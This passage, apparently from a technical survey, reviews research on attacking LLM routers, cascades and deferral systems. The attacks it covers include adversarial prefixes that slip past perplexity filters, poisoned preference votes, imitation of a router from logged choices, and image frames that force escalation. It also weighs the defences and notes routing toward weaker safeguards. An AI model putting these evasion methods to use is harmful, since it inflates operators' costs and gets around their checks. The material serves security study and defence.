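Because an attacker may not have access to the router's scores, Shafran and colleagues tried prefixes made for one router on the other three. The average upgrade rate was 57% on multiple-choice questions and 73% on mathematics problems. On multiple choice, the rate ranged from 16% to 82% depending on the pair of routers, but an attacker whose first prefix fails can try another.

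They also tried their 40 prefixes on commercial routers in late 2024, using the 72 open-ended questions. On Unify, the prefixes redirected between 79% and 91% of the questions that would have gone to the weak model to the strong one, and the total cost rose from $0.13 to about $0.22. OpenRouter normally sent 96% of the questions to Llama-3-70b and the rest to GPT-4o. Nine of the 40 prefixes made it send every question to GPT-4o, which raised the cost from $0.03 to $0.25, and the others had no effect.

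NotDiamond resisted the attack best, with upgrade rates between 15% and 21%. It already sent 82% of the unaltered questions to the strong model, which left fewer to upgrade but also meant it was saving less. That high starting rate doesn't fully explain the result, because with a different strong model NotDiamond sent up only 54% of ordinary questions, and the prefixes still moved just 13% to 16% of the rest. The company doesn't publish how its router works, so it's hard to say why it was more resistant.

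Attackers can also steer requests toward the weak model, whether to spoil other people's answers or to reach a model with weaker safeguards.

### Why perplexity filters fail

The obvious defense is to look for gibberish. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, and it is very high for a string of random-looking tokens. Calculating it with a small, old model such as GPT-2 takes very little compute, which matters because a defense that used as much compute as the strong model would wipe out the savings from routing.

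The filter worked well against the original prefixes. For the similarity router, a threshold of 55 caught 97% of the altered mathematics problems and wrongly flagged 3% of the ordinary ones. Shafran and colleagues then changed the search to also favor prefixes with about the same perplexity as an ordinary question. In their example, the filter caught none of the altered problems at the same threshold.

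A broader measure is the chance that the filter rates an altered question as stranger than an ordinary one; random guessing would give 50%. Across ten prefixes per router, this chance averaged between 66% and 71% on mathematics problems and between 50% and 55% on the other benchmarks.

The filter weakened the attack but did not stop it. Against the BERT classifier on multiple-choice questions, the upgrade rate fell from 100% to 66%. The lowest rate for any combination of router and benchmark fell from 73% to 51%, which is still enough to break the cap.

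Choosing the threshold is also difficult. Zhang and colleagues set theirs at about 224, the highest perplexity of any ordinary query in their data, so that it would never flag an honest user. That threshold missed every altered multiple-choice question, including those with unreadable prefixes. A short prefix on a long question raised the average perplexity only from about 27 to 74.

A low threshold has the opposite problem, because legitimate text can also have high perplexity. Shafran and colleagues mention one model's rhyming proof that the square root of 2 is irrational, which had a perplexity of 166. Lists, code and equations sometimes scored high too. The proof was an answer, not a request, but people often paste code and equations into their requests, and a filter set at 55 could well flag some of those requests.

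### Odd requests with no search behind them

A much simpler input, an instruction to treat the query as complex, can also disturb a router. Shafran and colleagues tried four wordings of this instruction, and they worked badly for most combinations of router and benchmark. With the matrix-factorization router, none of the four moved any request from the weak model to the strong one, and on mathematics problems all four moved every request bound for the strong model to the weak one. But with the BERT classifier as the router, one wording moved nearly all requests bound for the weak model to the strong one.

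These routers only turn text into a number, so they score an instruction like any other text, and nobody can tell from its meaning whether it will raise or lower the score. A customer can argue with an LLM support agent, by contrast, because the agent follows what she writes.

Random tokens, chosen without any search, worked better than might be expected. On the similarity router, they sent the strong model 97% of the open-ended questions that would otherwise have gone to the weak one. On the matrix-factorization router, they did so for only 6% of multiple-choice questions. Most of the other results were between a third and two thirds. Random tokens differ from random keystrokes because they include whole words and fragments from many languages. Still, this is among the more direct evidence on how nonsense affects a router, and it suggests that nonsense often triggers an upgrade by chance.

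The largest shift in routing came from ordinary questions, with no attack involved. Shafran and colleagues had set the thresholds for the open-ended benchmark using about 55,000 queries from a public chat site, aiming to send half to the strong model. When they applied the same thresholds to the multiple-choice and mathematics questions, about 98% went to the strong model.

This may be partly because routers respond more to a question's type than to its difficulty. For *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2026) built a benchmark of deliberately simple questions, sorted by category, and ran it on three routers trained on human preferences and two commercial ones. A BERT-based router sent every coding and mathematics query to the strongest model, even when a cheaper one would have been good enough.

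*How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (2025), an earlier version of the same work, reports that a router based on a language model sent 100% of simple mathematics problems and 92% of simple coding tasks to the strong model, but only 55% of writing tasks. Two other routers sent 64% and 70% of the simple mathematics problems to the strong model, but only 7% and 24% of programming puzzles from LeetCode, a site where people practice for job interviews. If a router sends simple mathematics to the strong model more often than interview puzzles, a sender can find text that it misroutes without a sophisticated search.

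### What forced requests cost

Suppose a writing app pays $0.001 when the weak model answers and $0.02 when the strong one does. If 20% of requests go to the strong model, the average cost per request is

0.2 × $0.02 + 0.8 × $0.001 = $0.0048

If every request goes to the strong model, the average cost per request is $0.02, about 4.2 times as much. The bill for a million requests rises from $4,800 to $20,000. A threshold that mistakenly sends 98% of requests to the strong model costs about $19,600, almost as much as an attack that escalates every request.

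If only 10% of requests carry a prefix that always works, the average cost rises by about a third, to roughly $0.0063.

These prices also show how the arbitrage motive works. If the app charges $0.01 per request, it makes about half a cent on an average honest request and loses a cent on each forced one, while the sender pays one cent for an answer that would cost two cents directly. The app starts losing money once forced requests pass about 34% of the total. One person saving a cent at a time is hardly a threat, but someone who resells access to the strong model through the app, or runs large batches of work through it, could be.

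Per-user monitoring is meant to catch heavy use of that kind. Shafran and colleagues suggest that the operator look for users whose requests reach the strong model unusually often, or give each user a threshold that adjusts to keep the share of their requests sent to that model steady. They discuss this defense but didn't test it. Because it ignores the text of the requests, an attacker can't get around it by making the prefix look more natural.

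A per-user cap would also catch honest people. If a router sends every coding question to the strong model, as the one Kassem and colleagues describe does, a programmer who asks only coding questions has the same record as an attacker. The cap would make the programmer's answers worse for no good reason. Users with little history are also a problem, because the operator can't yet know what is normal for them.

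Attackers can exploit this by opening new accounts, even one for each request, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much money or effort it takes to open an account. If the app flags a user after 20 forced requests, each account saves the attacker 20 cents at the prices above. Opening an account that requires a payment card or a phone number probably takes more than 20 cents' worth of money or effort, so monitoring could stop most arbitrage. It would do less against someone who wants to hurt the company and is willing to spend money to do it.

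### Readable text and planted ratings

Attackers can use readable text instead of gibberish. Lin, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Life-Cycle Routing Vulnerabilities of LLM Router*, found that queries that routers confidently send to the strong model tend to be long and formally structured, with words like "instruction" and "definition". They had GPT-4o use those features to write generic opening text that could be added to any simple question without changing its meaning. With this text, 69% of simple questions reached the strong model under the LLM scorer, 37% under matrix factorization and 30% under similarity ranking. A method that used the LLM scorer's internal parameters reached 76.5%.

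Those percentages include every simple question that reached the strong model, including any that the router would have sent there anyway. The average rise in the router's score measures the text's effect more directly. It was 40 percentage points for the LLM scorer, 24 for matrix factorization and 15 for similarity ranking.

Lin and colleagues conclude that routers without trained parameters are the most robust and complex ones the least. Two other results conflict with this. When Zhang and colleagues tried the same kind of readable text on mathematics problems, the order was reversed, with upgrade rates of 79% for similarity ranking, 63% for matrix factorization and 41% for the LLM scorer. Shafran and colleagues' prefixes also caused the similarity router to send the strong model at least 90% of the requests that would otherwise have gone to the weak one.

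The similarity router's scores seem to be very close together. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, prefixes found by search raised its average score by less than two percentage points, which was enough to send 90% of the questions bound for the weak model to the strong one instead. A small rise in the score is therefore little evidence that the router is safe.

Perplexity filters do not catch added text that is readable. On mathematics problems, Zhang and colleagues found an average perplexity of 44 with the text and 39 without it, and their filter caught none of the altered queries. The text added about 250 characters to each question, so a length limit would catch some of it, but it would also affect people who explain their problems in detail.

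Lin and colleagues also tested an attack on the router's training. Many routers are trained on votes from public websites where anyone can compare two models' answers. An attacker can submit questions that contain a rare phrase and always vote for the strong model. A router trained on those votes learns to link the phrase with the strong model, so the attacker can later use the phrase to force an escalation.

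Planted votes made the attack succeed 86% of the time against the matrix-factorization router and 98% against the LLM scorer. Accuracy on ordinary questions fell by only 0.2% and 4.8% respectively, so the operator of the matrix-factorization router would have had little reason to suspect an attack. The similarity router was almost immune, with a success rate of 0% for a short phrase and 1.3% for a long one. This supports Lin and colleagues' view of simple routers better than their results on altered requests do.

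The attack needed many planted votes, possibly nearly 4,000, all containing the same strange phrase. Lin and colleagues altered 10% of the data, choosing the simplest questions, and Zhang and colleagues count 38,547 questions in the collection. A website that checks for repeated text could probably find the planted votes, and an operator can run the same check before training. Lin and colleagues suggest training routers on attack examples and combining simple routers with complex ones, but they tested neither idea.

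### Learning a router's habits for 98 cents

A stronger attack needs only the name of the model that answered each question. Tang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Route to Rome Attack*, sent 120 ordinary questions to a router and recorded which model handled each one. They used the records to build an imitation of the router, combining several open-source routers with a small new one, and searched for text that fooled the imitation. They added this text after the question instead of before it. The 120 questions cost $0.98 on OpenRouter.

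Tang and colleagues report the share of all questions that reached a strong model, averaged over six benchmarks. Their suffixes raised this share from 40% to 89% for the BERT classifier, from 56% to 95% for matrix factorization, from 24% to 77% for similarity ranking and from 62% to 81% for the LLM scorer. For P2L, a router that ranks many models at once, the share rose only from 67% to 74%, and asking the model to think step by step raised it as much.

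On OpenRouter the share rose from 27% to 74% on average, but the gain depended heavily on the type of question. The share rose from 12% to 89% on multiple choice, but only from 57% to 61% on hard questions from real users. The starting figures are also unstable. On mathematics problems, three runs without any attack averaged 37% with a standard deviation of 53 percentage points, so the router must have behaved very differently from one run to another. The attack clearly raised the share on multiple choice, but the average gain of 47 points could easily be wrong by many points.

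The price per million tokens rose 2.7-fold on multiple-choice questions and 2.9-fold on RouterArena, a benchmark of varied questions. The average RouterArena answer also grew from 356 to 740 tokens. If both increases apply to the same requests, each request cost about six times as much. On short factual questions, answers became half as long, which would offset much of the price increase.

Tang and colleagues also tried the suffixes on the GPT-5 web interface, where OpenAI's router chose between a quick mode and a slower reasoning mode. The interface didn't show which mode was used, so the evidence is indirect. A model acting as judge preferred the answers to the altered questions in 32 of 50 cases (64%). Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in fifteen.

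The other evidence comes from a classifier that estimates from an answer's wording whether the reasoning mode produced it. With the suffixes, its average score rose from 0.41 to 0.69, compared with averages of 0.87 for known reasoning answers and 0.23 for known quick ones. The shift is large, but a strange suffix might change how a model writes without changing which model answers. Tang and colleagues found that the suffixes didn't reduce GPT-4's accuracy on 30 mathematics problems, but this doesn't show whether they changed its writing style. The suffixes probably did influence the GPT-5 router, but there is no reliable estimate of how often.

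One defense tested was inserting spaces into the suffix to try to break it up, but this had little effect. The share of hard user questions reaching the strong model fell from 84% to 81% for the BERT classifier and from 83% to 73% for GraphRouter, and it stayed at 100% for another router.

Hiding the model's name would disrupt the attack more, because the attacker needs the name to build the imitation. But OpenRouter, NotDiamond and Microsoft's Azure router all list their models and report which one answered, and customers need that information to check their bills. An app can more easily hide the name from its own users. Even then, a user who guesses which commercial router the app uses could buy access to it and study it. Per-user monitoring wouldn't help at this stage, since the attacker's 120 questions are ordinary.

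### RerouteGuard and attackers who adapt

Zhang and colleagues built RerouteGuard, a detector for altered requests. They first showed that general-purpose defenses do badly. Prompt Guard, Meta's filter for attempts to manipulate a model, caught most of the altered requests but also flagged nearly all the ordinary ones. Llama Guard, which looks for unsafe content, did no better than guessing, as might be expected when the underlying question is harmless. A majority vote among four routers stopped almost none of the attacks, because the added text fooled most of the routers at once.

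The RerouteGuard detector is trained on pairs of queries to classify whether both belong to the same group, ordinary or altered. It pairs each new request with four known ordinary queries, and if it classifies most of the pairs as mismatched, it blocks the request before it reaches the router. The check takes 0.009 seconds, while the four routers take from 0.04 to 8 seconds.

The pairs mattered. A version that learned to label single queries did well on open-ended questions but flagged more than 85% of ordinary multiple-choice and mathematics questions as attacks. It had apparently learned to recognize chat and flag everything else. The threshold that sent 98% of exam questions to the strong model had the same flaw.

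With pairs, RerouteGuard's accuracy was above 99% on four sets of questions, and attacks on the simplest set, which had succeeded nearly every time, never succeeded. The test prefixes were new to the detector but came from the same three methods as its training prefixes, so the accuracy figure measures how well it recognizes new examples of known attacks.

Zhang and colleagues tested RerouteGuard against attackers who adapt to it. They gave the attacker the detector's output and changed the search to look for prefixes that would fool both the router and the detector. An attacker who could see only scores never succeeded. One who could also use the internal parameters of both systems succeeded between 26% and 32% of the time, depending on the router, compared with 86% to 99% without the detector. Few attackers will have that much access unless the operator uses published software without retraining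 it.

The test did not include an adaptive version of the readable-text attack, on the grounds that the original doesn't use feedback. But a person can easily reword a paragraph until it stops getting blocked. RerouteGuard also has no published test against Tang and colleagues' suffixes, which go at the end of the question instead of the start and come from a different kind of search.

False alarms may matter more to an operator than missed attacks. RerouteGuard's accuracy on 11,421 genuinely complex questions was 96%, which implies that it flagged about 4% of them. Suppose the writing app gets 10,000 requests a day, including 2,000 that are hard and honest and 100 that are forced. The detector would block about 80 of the hard, honest requests. Stopping all 100 forced requests would save $0.019 each, the difference between the two models' prices. The total, $1.90 a day, is too little to justify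 turning away those honest users.

The balance changes if there are hundreds of thousands of forced requests, or if the operator does something milder than blocking. Shafran and colleagues mention sending flagged requests to the weak model. A forced request then goes to the model that was adequate for it anyway, and an honest user gets a poorer answer instead of none. The app could also let users whose requests were flagged retry with the strong model, and count how often each account does so.

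## Cascades that pass a request on when the first model is unsure

A router picks a model from the request alone, while a cascade runs the weak model first and then uses its answer to decide whether to pass the request on. The prefixes used to manipulate routers aren't designed to lower a model's confidence in its own answer.

A cascade runs the weak model on every request, so an escalated request incurs the cost of both models. At the writing app's prices, that is $0.001 for the weak model plus $0.02 for the strong one, or $0.021. The average cost per request is $0.003 if 10% of requests escalate, but seven times as high if they all do, in which case the app would save money by dropping the weak model. In ordinary use, though, cascades can save a lot. *When Efficiency Backfires* cites a cost reduction of up to 98.3% for FrugalGPT, an early LLM cascade, compared with a single strong model.

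FrugalGPT and many later cascades use a separate small language model to predict whether the weak model's answer is right. Other cascades calculate a confidence score from the weak model's own output.

### Three confidence signals

In *FORCED DEFERRAL*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) attacked cascades of multimodal models, which can answer questions about images. The weak model answered multiple-choice questions by writing the letter of its answer, followed by a short explanation. Liu and colleagues tested three confidence signals.

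**Answer-token probability** is the probability that the weak model gives to the letter it writes:

p(letter | image, question)

If the model writes B and gave B a probability of 0.85, the confidence is 0.85, whatever the explanation looks like.

**Inverse perplexity** covers the whole response. Low perplexity here means that the model found its own text easy to predict, so the inverse rises with confidence. For a response of N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N, it is

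exp[(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N]

The score is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so a single improbable token can lower it sharply. If four tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the score is 0.52, while their ordinary average is 0.70.

**Agreement between sampled answers** doesn't require any probabilities. The system asks the weak model the same question several times, with some randomness, and checks how many words the responses share. The Jaccard similarity of two responses is the number of different words they have in common divided by the number of different words in both together. "A red van" and "the red van" share two words out of four, so their similarity is 0.5. For m responses with word sets S₁ to S_m, the score is

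(1/m²) Σᵢ Σⱼ |Sᵢ ∩ Sⱼ| / |Sᵢ ∪ Sⱼ|

Liu and colleagues used five responses. Their average includes each response's comparison with itself, which always gives 1, so the score can't fall below 0.2 even if no two responses share a word.

### A frame that makes the weak model unsure

The attacker in this study wants a correct answer from the strong model at the provider's expense, so the attack has to lower the weak model's confidence without making the question harder for the strong model. Liu and colleagues assume the attacker can study the weak model's internal scores beforehand, for example because the model is open source. The attacker doesn't know which confidence signal the provider uses or where the threshold is. The attack changes only the image, and the same change has to work on any image, so the attacker has to search for it only once.

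The Forced Deferral Attack shrinks the picture slightly and puts a patterned frame around it, so the frame doesn't cover any of the original. In the main experiments, the frame took up about 14% of the area. A change spread over the whole image would alter whatever the question was about, and a patch in one corner could hide it. A frame avoids both problems. However, very wide frames left less room for the picture and reduced accuracy in the tests.

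Because the attacker doesn't know which signal the cascade uses, the attack targets the weak model's next-token probabilities, which all three signals depend on. At each step of its response, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. When one token gets most of the probability, the chosen letter has a high score, the geometric mean is high, and repeated samples tend to agree. If the frame flattens the distribution, meaning that it spreads the probability over more tokens, all three signals fall.

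Liu and colleagues searched for a frame that brings the weak model's token probabilities close to a flattened version of their normal values. If the model normally gives three candidate tokens probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, the flattened version might be 0.58, 0.26 and 0.16, which keeps the same order with much less certainty. Aiming for the flattest possible distribution, in which every token has the same probability, would discard everything the model had inferred from the picture.

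On one benchmark, a cascade's accuracy rose from 74% on ordinary questions to 90% with the flattened target, but was 73% with the uniform one. The accuracy figures alone are not enough to tell whether the uniform version failed to trigger escalation or made the questions harder for the strong model.

### What the attack gained

Liu and colleagues used two pairs of models: a small and a large Gemma 4 model from Google, and Qwen3-VL models with 2 billion and 32 billion parameters. The questions came from MMBench (a general test of visual understanding), MMMU (which covers many academic disciplines) and ScienceQA. With the frame, close to 100% of requests reached the strong model at most calibrated escalation rates, including low ones.

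All three confidence signals fell. On MMMU, the small Gemma model's average answer-token probability dropped from 0.87 to 0.04, its inverse perplexity from 0.86 to 0.49 and its agreement score from 0.55 to 0.30. The small Qwen model's scores dropped from 0.73 to 0.09, from 0.80 to 0.59 and from 0.48 to 0.24, respectively. The agreement score can't go below 0.2, which makes Qwen's drop on that measure look smaller than it is. The scores imply that the average similarity between two different Qwen responses fell from about 0.35 to 0.05.

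The answer-token probability of 0.04 means that most of the probability went to tokens that aren't valid answers. If the model had divided it all among the four letters, the likeliest would have received at least 0.25. A provider might be able to detect the attack by checking for this, since a hard but legitimate question would more likely leave the probability spread among the letters. Liu and colleagues didn't test such a check, and it would work only where the possible answers form a short list.

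The table shows the accuracy of the whole cascade at a calibrated escalation rate of 10%, with answer-token probability as the signal. The last column gives the result when the strong model came from the other family.

| Weak model and benchmark | No attack | Attack, same family | Attack, other family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, MMBench | 0.744 | 0.897 | 0.880 |
| Gemma, MMMU | 0.402 | 0.551 | 0.591 |
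| Gemma, ScienceQA | 0.748 | 0.873 | 0.956 |
| Qwen, MMBench | 0.802 | 0.889 | 0.906 |
| Qwen, MMMU | 0.420 | 0.597 | 0.567 |
| Qwen, ScienceQA | 0.884 | 0.949 | 0.876 |

The MMBench test set had only 117 questions, so the rise from 0.744 to 0.897 means 105 right answers instead of 87. That increase is too large to attribute to chance, but small differences on this benchmark mean little. For example, a frame a quarter as wide scored 0.889, which is one fewer right answer. The MMMU and ScienceQA test sets were larger, with 910 and 2,017 questions.

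The attack benefits the sender only if the strong model is better at the task. Without an attack, the cascade with the small Qwen model answered 88.4% of ScienceQA questions correctly. When the attack sent the questions to the large Gemma model, accuracy was 87.6%, so the sender would have gained nothing.

A frame trained on MMBench worked nearly as well on MMMU and ScienceQA as frames trained on those benchmarks. An attacker therefore doesn't need examples of the questions that a particular service receives. But the test used the same weak model throughout, so an attacker who has to guess which weak model a company runs may do worse.

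### Defences against the frame

Liu and colleagues tried three simple ways to disrupt the pattern before it reaches the weak model. Reducing the number of colors had little effect. Random noise weakened the attack only at low calibrated rates. JPEG compression worked best but still didn't bring escalation back to its normal level.

The experiments did not include cropping, which seems the obvious response to a pattern at the edge of a picture. Cropping would remove part of some honest users' images, and an attacker could spread the pattern over the whole picture instead. That version of the attack reached an accuracy of 0.863 on MMBench with the Gemma models and answer-token probability as the signal, well above the 0.744 without an attack. With agreement between samples as the signal, it reached only 0.752. A provider that crops images and compares sampled answers might therefore prevent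 most of the attacker's gain, but would have to run the weak model several times for each request.

Similar attacks existed before LLM cascades. A multi-exit network is a single model that can stop partway through its calculation once it is confident enough. *A Panda?* (2020) examined whether small changes to an image could cancel this saving in computation. It also considered systems that split the work between a small local model and a larger remote one, where the attack would force extra network traffic. The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) reports that the resulting attack, DeepSloth, removed 90–100% of the benefit of stopping early. When the attacker had full access to the network, DeepSloth also cut accuracy by 75–99%, so a sender who wanted a good answer couldn't have used it.

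The survey also covers defences for multi-exit language models. Adversarial training, which adds attacked examples to a model's training data, failed against slowdown attacks. Cleaning up the input first, for example by having a conversational model rewrite it, worked comparatively well. In a cascade, however, that rewriting would require running another model on every request, so it would have to use little compute.

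### When escalation also makes the answer worse

Text cascades with a separate judging model need a different attack. *When Efficiency Backfires* alternates between targeting the weak model and the judge, adding text that works on both, because attacking only one isn't enough. If the attack only confuses the weak model, the judge may detect the bad answer and pass the request to the strong model, which can correct it. The judge may also still accept a confident answer from the weak model when the attack affects only the judge.

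An attacker can aim for high costs or for wrong answers by adjusting how often the judge passes requests on. The largest effects were a 148.9% rise in token cost, a 108.9% rise in running time and an 84.6% fall in accuracy, though not all in the same attack. In one test on news headlines, the ordinary cascade was right 78% of the time. When the attack pushed as many requests as possible to the strong model, the cost rose by about two thirds and accuracy fell to 63%, evidently because the added text made the task harder for the strong model too.

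That attack wouldn't help a customer who wants a better answer, but it might help someone trying to raise the company's costs. It also worked, though less well, on cascades built from models the attacker hadn't studied.

Filters for strange text only partly reduced the damage. The strictest filter removed roughly 80% of the attacks on the headlines test, but it interfered with about 46% of harmless inputs. A gentler filter that looked for unusual character patterns interfered with 6.5% of harmless inputs at its strictest setting and stopped only about a quarter of the attacks.

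*When Efficiency Backfires* advises operators to watch for abnormal escalation patterns and to test cascades under attack, not just on clean data. But as with routers, a sudden rise in strong-model use could also come from honest customers asking harder questions.

### Why damaged images may not escalate

In the Forced Deferral experiments, making an input unusual wasn't enough to force escalation. When Liu and colleagues blurred images to mimic an out-of-focus camera, the share that reached the strong model barely changed. Instructing the weak model to question its first choice raised escalation only moderately. The frame worked because the search had shaped it to lower this weak model's confidence.

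Random text had more effect on the cascades in *When Efficiency Backfires*. Adding it to a request, without any search, noticeably raised costs and reduced accuracy. Random tokens also led several routers to pick the strong model. The difference may come from the kind of input or from how each system measures confidence. No experiment has compared blur and random text on the same cascade.

Mitra, Kushwaha and Bießmann (2026), in *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations*, found that damage to an image can even reduce escalation. Their study, which involved no attacker, used Gatekeeper, a cascade that accepts a small image classifier's answer when its highest class probability is at least 0.7 and otherwise calls a larger classifier. The images came from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small photos with 10 and 100 classes respectively.

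Some tests added noise, blur, weather effects or digital damage to single images. Noise did the most harm, and at its most severe it cut the cascade's accuracy from 92.2% to about 38% on CIFAR-10 and from 74.4% to about 10% on CIFAR-100.

The failures had different causes. On CIFAR-10 with mild noise, the large model was still right 84% of the time, compared with 67% for the small one, so escalation could have helped. But the small model's confidence no longer showed which images it was getting wrong. Mitra and colleagues score this on a scale where 0 means the cascade chooses images at random and 1 means it passes on exactly the right ones. Noise lowered the score from 0.686 to about 0.35. On CIFAR-100, severe noise also ruined the large model's answers, so choosing more accurately which images to escalate would have gained little.

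Other tests used sequences of 30 frames with gradually increasing damage. The damage lowered the cascade's escalation rate from 50.5% to 34–39% on CIFAR-10 and from 78.7% to 59–62% on CIFAR-100. Accuracy fell from 92.2% to 80–85% on CIFAR-10 and from 74.4% to 51–59% on CIFAR-100. The cascade's predictions also changed less often from one frame to the next, which an operator could mistake for a sign that it was working well.

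*When Efficiency Backfires* gives a formula that helps explain why less escalation can mean more errors. In a two-tier cascade, the accuracy lost by not using the strong model for everything is

share of requests the weak model keeps × the accuracy gap between the models on those requests

Damage to the images can increase both the share the weak model keeps and its accuracy gap with the strong model on that share. If the weak model keeps half the images and is 4 percentage points less accurate on them than the strong model, the cascade is 2 points less accurate than the strong model alone. If damage raises the share to 65% and the gap to 20 points, the cascade is 13 points less accurate.

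These classifiers were small and may not behave like multimodal LLMs. Mitra and colleagues also chose the version of Gatekeeper that was most accurate on clean images, but that version scored lowest at choosing what to escalate. Other versions might have performed differently. They estimate that the CIFAR-100 cascade produced a tenth of the carbon emissions of the large model alone, which is hard to reconcile with the cascade sending about 79% of clean images to that model.

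Still, the study is good evidence that an operator can't rely on a cascade to escalate odd inputs. The weak model may give a wrong answer to a customer with a poor camera, even though a sender with a carefully designed frame reaches the strong model.

### Learning which expert should answer

A company can also train a rule, called a rejector, to choose among several models and people. This extends learned deferral to more than one expert. Like a router, the rejector uses the input to choose before any model or person answers.

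Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, trained a classifier together with a rejector, which decides when to pass a case to a single expert. In their example, the expert handles a large group of cases perfectly, and a simple classifier can learn a smaller group but can't learn both groups well. If engineers train the classifier without considering the expert, it fits both groups poorly. Joint training lets it specialize in the cases that the expert doesn't cover.

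Companies often have to use the models and staff they already have. In the two-stage version, engineers leave these models and people, called experts, as they are and train only the rule that chooses among them. Mao (2025), in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*, calls this version crucial in practice. In *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), the main model is one of the experts.

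Montreuil and colleagues number the main model 0 and the other experts 1 to J. If r(x) is the number that the rule picks for input x, the two-stage loss is

c₀·1[r(x) = 0] + c₁·1[r(x) = 1] + … + c_J·1[r(x) = J]

Each 1[…] equals 1 if the bracketed statement is true and 0 otherwise, so the loss is the cost of the chosen expert. That cost measures the expert's error, plus a fee for consulting the expert if it isn't the main model.

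Suppose an error costs 1, a generalist charges 0.1, and a specialist charges 0.3. On a particular photo, the main model is wrong, but the generalist and the specialist are both right. The rule should pick the generalist, at a cost of 0.1. An attacker who gets the photo sent to the specialist instead adds 0.2 to the cost without changing the answer.

The loss jumps whenever the rule switches from one expert to another, so standard training methods can't minimize it directly. Engineers instead minimize a smoother substitute, called a surrogate loss.

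### Sending work to the wrong expert

Montreuil and colleagues tested attacks that make very small changes to the input. In their image classification test, each color value could change by at most about 3% of its range. In an untargeted attack, the attacker tries to move the image from the best expert to any worse one. In a targeted attack, the attacker tries to send it to a specific expert, such as a business partner or someone they want to overload.

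The standard loss doesn't measure overload, because it adds the same penalty for an expert's first case of the day as for the thousandth, while a person can handle only so many cases in a shift. The experiments measured accuracy but not waiting times, so they show that an attacker can direct work to one expert but not how much delay this would cause.

The main test used CIFAR-100 and three simulated experts, which covered 58, 47 and 5 categories with some overlap. Each expert was right 94% of the time on its own categories and guessed at random on the rest. The table shows percentage accuracy for an ordinary rule, a rule trained with SARD (the defence proposed in the paper), and the targeted expert working alone.

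| Attack | Ordinary rule | SARD | Target working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8 | 67.0 | |
| Untargeted | 17.2 | 49.8 | |
| Main model | 61.1 | 64.8 | 61.0 |
| Expert 1 | 54.4 | 62.4 | 53.9 |
| Expert 2 | 45.4 | 62.1 | 45.1 |
| Expert 3 | 13.4 | 64.8 | 5.8 |

When the attack targeted the main model, expert 1 or expert 2, the system with the ordinary rule was about as accurate as that target working alone, which suggests that the attack sent almost every image to its target. When the attack targeted expert 3, the system was somewhat more accurate than that expert alone, so some images probably still went elsewhere. The untargeted attack did more harm than sending everything to expert 2, because it could pick the wrong expert for each image separately.

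The results were similar on Pascal VOC, a collection of photos in which the system had to find and label objects. The untargeted attack lowered the score from 44.4 to 9.7 with the ordinary rule, but only from 43.9 to 39.0 with SARD. The attacks were less effective in a test on California house prices. An attack designed to send cases to the worst expert raised the ordinary rule's typical error only from 0.17 to 0.21, although that expert's own error was 1.85. With SARD, the error stayed at or below 0.18 under every attack.

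### How the defence works and what it guarantees

SARD trains the rule to give nearly the same scores to an input and to slightly altered versions of it. For each expert, the training procedure searches for the small change to the input that most alters the gaps between that expert's score and the other experts' scores. It then adds a penalty proportional to how much those gaps change. As a result, an attacker needs a larger change to move an input from one expert to another.

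Montreuil and colleagues prove a property called consistency for the surrogate loss on which they base SARD. It means that a rule that comes close to the lowest possible surrogate loss also comes close to the lowest possible loss under attack. If the main model is within ε₀ of its best possible performance, and the rule is within ε₁ of the lowest surrogate loss, then in the most common version the loss under attack is within

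ε₀ + 0.69 ε₁

of its minimum. This simple form assumes that there is no restriction on what the models can learn.

The proof doesn't show that the minimum is low. If no rule can withstand the attack well, a consistent method only approaches a minimum that is still high. The guarantee is also weaker for SARD, which trains on a smoother loss that is easier to minimize. Its bound compares that loss with the minimum of the original surrogate, and the gap may not shrink to zero however long training lasts.

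The proof covers only small changes to an input and only attacks on the rule that picks the expert. It assumes that the experts' own answers stay the same. That assumption is reasonable for human experts, who would hardly notice a 3% change in a photo's colors, but image classifiers often make mistakes after such changes. The proof also doesn't cover random noise images, unfamiliar requests or a large patterned frame, because these go far beyond a small change.

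On CIFAR-100, the SARD defence lowers accuracy by 5.8 percentage points when nobody attacks. Under the untargeted attack, SARD has higher average accuracy than the ordinary rule once attackers send more than about 15% of the images. Above about 35%, using the main model for every image would be more accurate than either, at 61.0%, as long as the attacks don't affect that model's own answers. On Pascal VOC, the main model alone scored 39.5, about the same as SARD under attack, so the attack removed most of the advantage of having other experts.

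## Safety classifiers that send flagged requests to a weaker model

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began using safety classifiers that send potentially dangerous requests to a less capable model than the one the user chose. This differs from routers and cascades, which send requests that look hard to a more capable model.

Triggering the switch to the weaker model gets the sender a worse answer, so nobody would do it to save money. Someone might still do it to find out what the classifier misses, to use up capacity that other customers need, or to get another person's session downgraded.

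The best-documented case is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on June 9, 2026. It uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers with fewer safeguards only to vetted organizations. Anthropic judged that the model's skills in areas such as cybersecurity and biology could help people cause serious harm. When a classifier flagged a request in those areas, Anthropic's next most capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it instead.

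### Why a weaker model answers

Anthropic argued that an answer from Opus 4.8 is a far better experience than a refusal. Falling back to Opus 4.8 also limits the danger from requests that the classifier flags correctly. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, the model performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks with the classifiers on.

A milder penalty for harmless requests also makes it reasonable to flag more of them. Suppose a request has probability q of being dangerous. If H is the cost of letting the strong model answer a dangerous request and F is the cost of flagging a harmless one, the operator should flag the request when

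q × H > (1 − q) × F

If H is 10,000 times F, the operator should flag any request with more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being dangerous. If a fallback bothers honest users only a fifth as much as a refusal, the threshold drops to about 1 in 50,000. This assumes the weaker model can't do the same damage.

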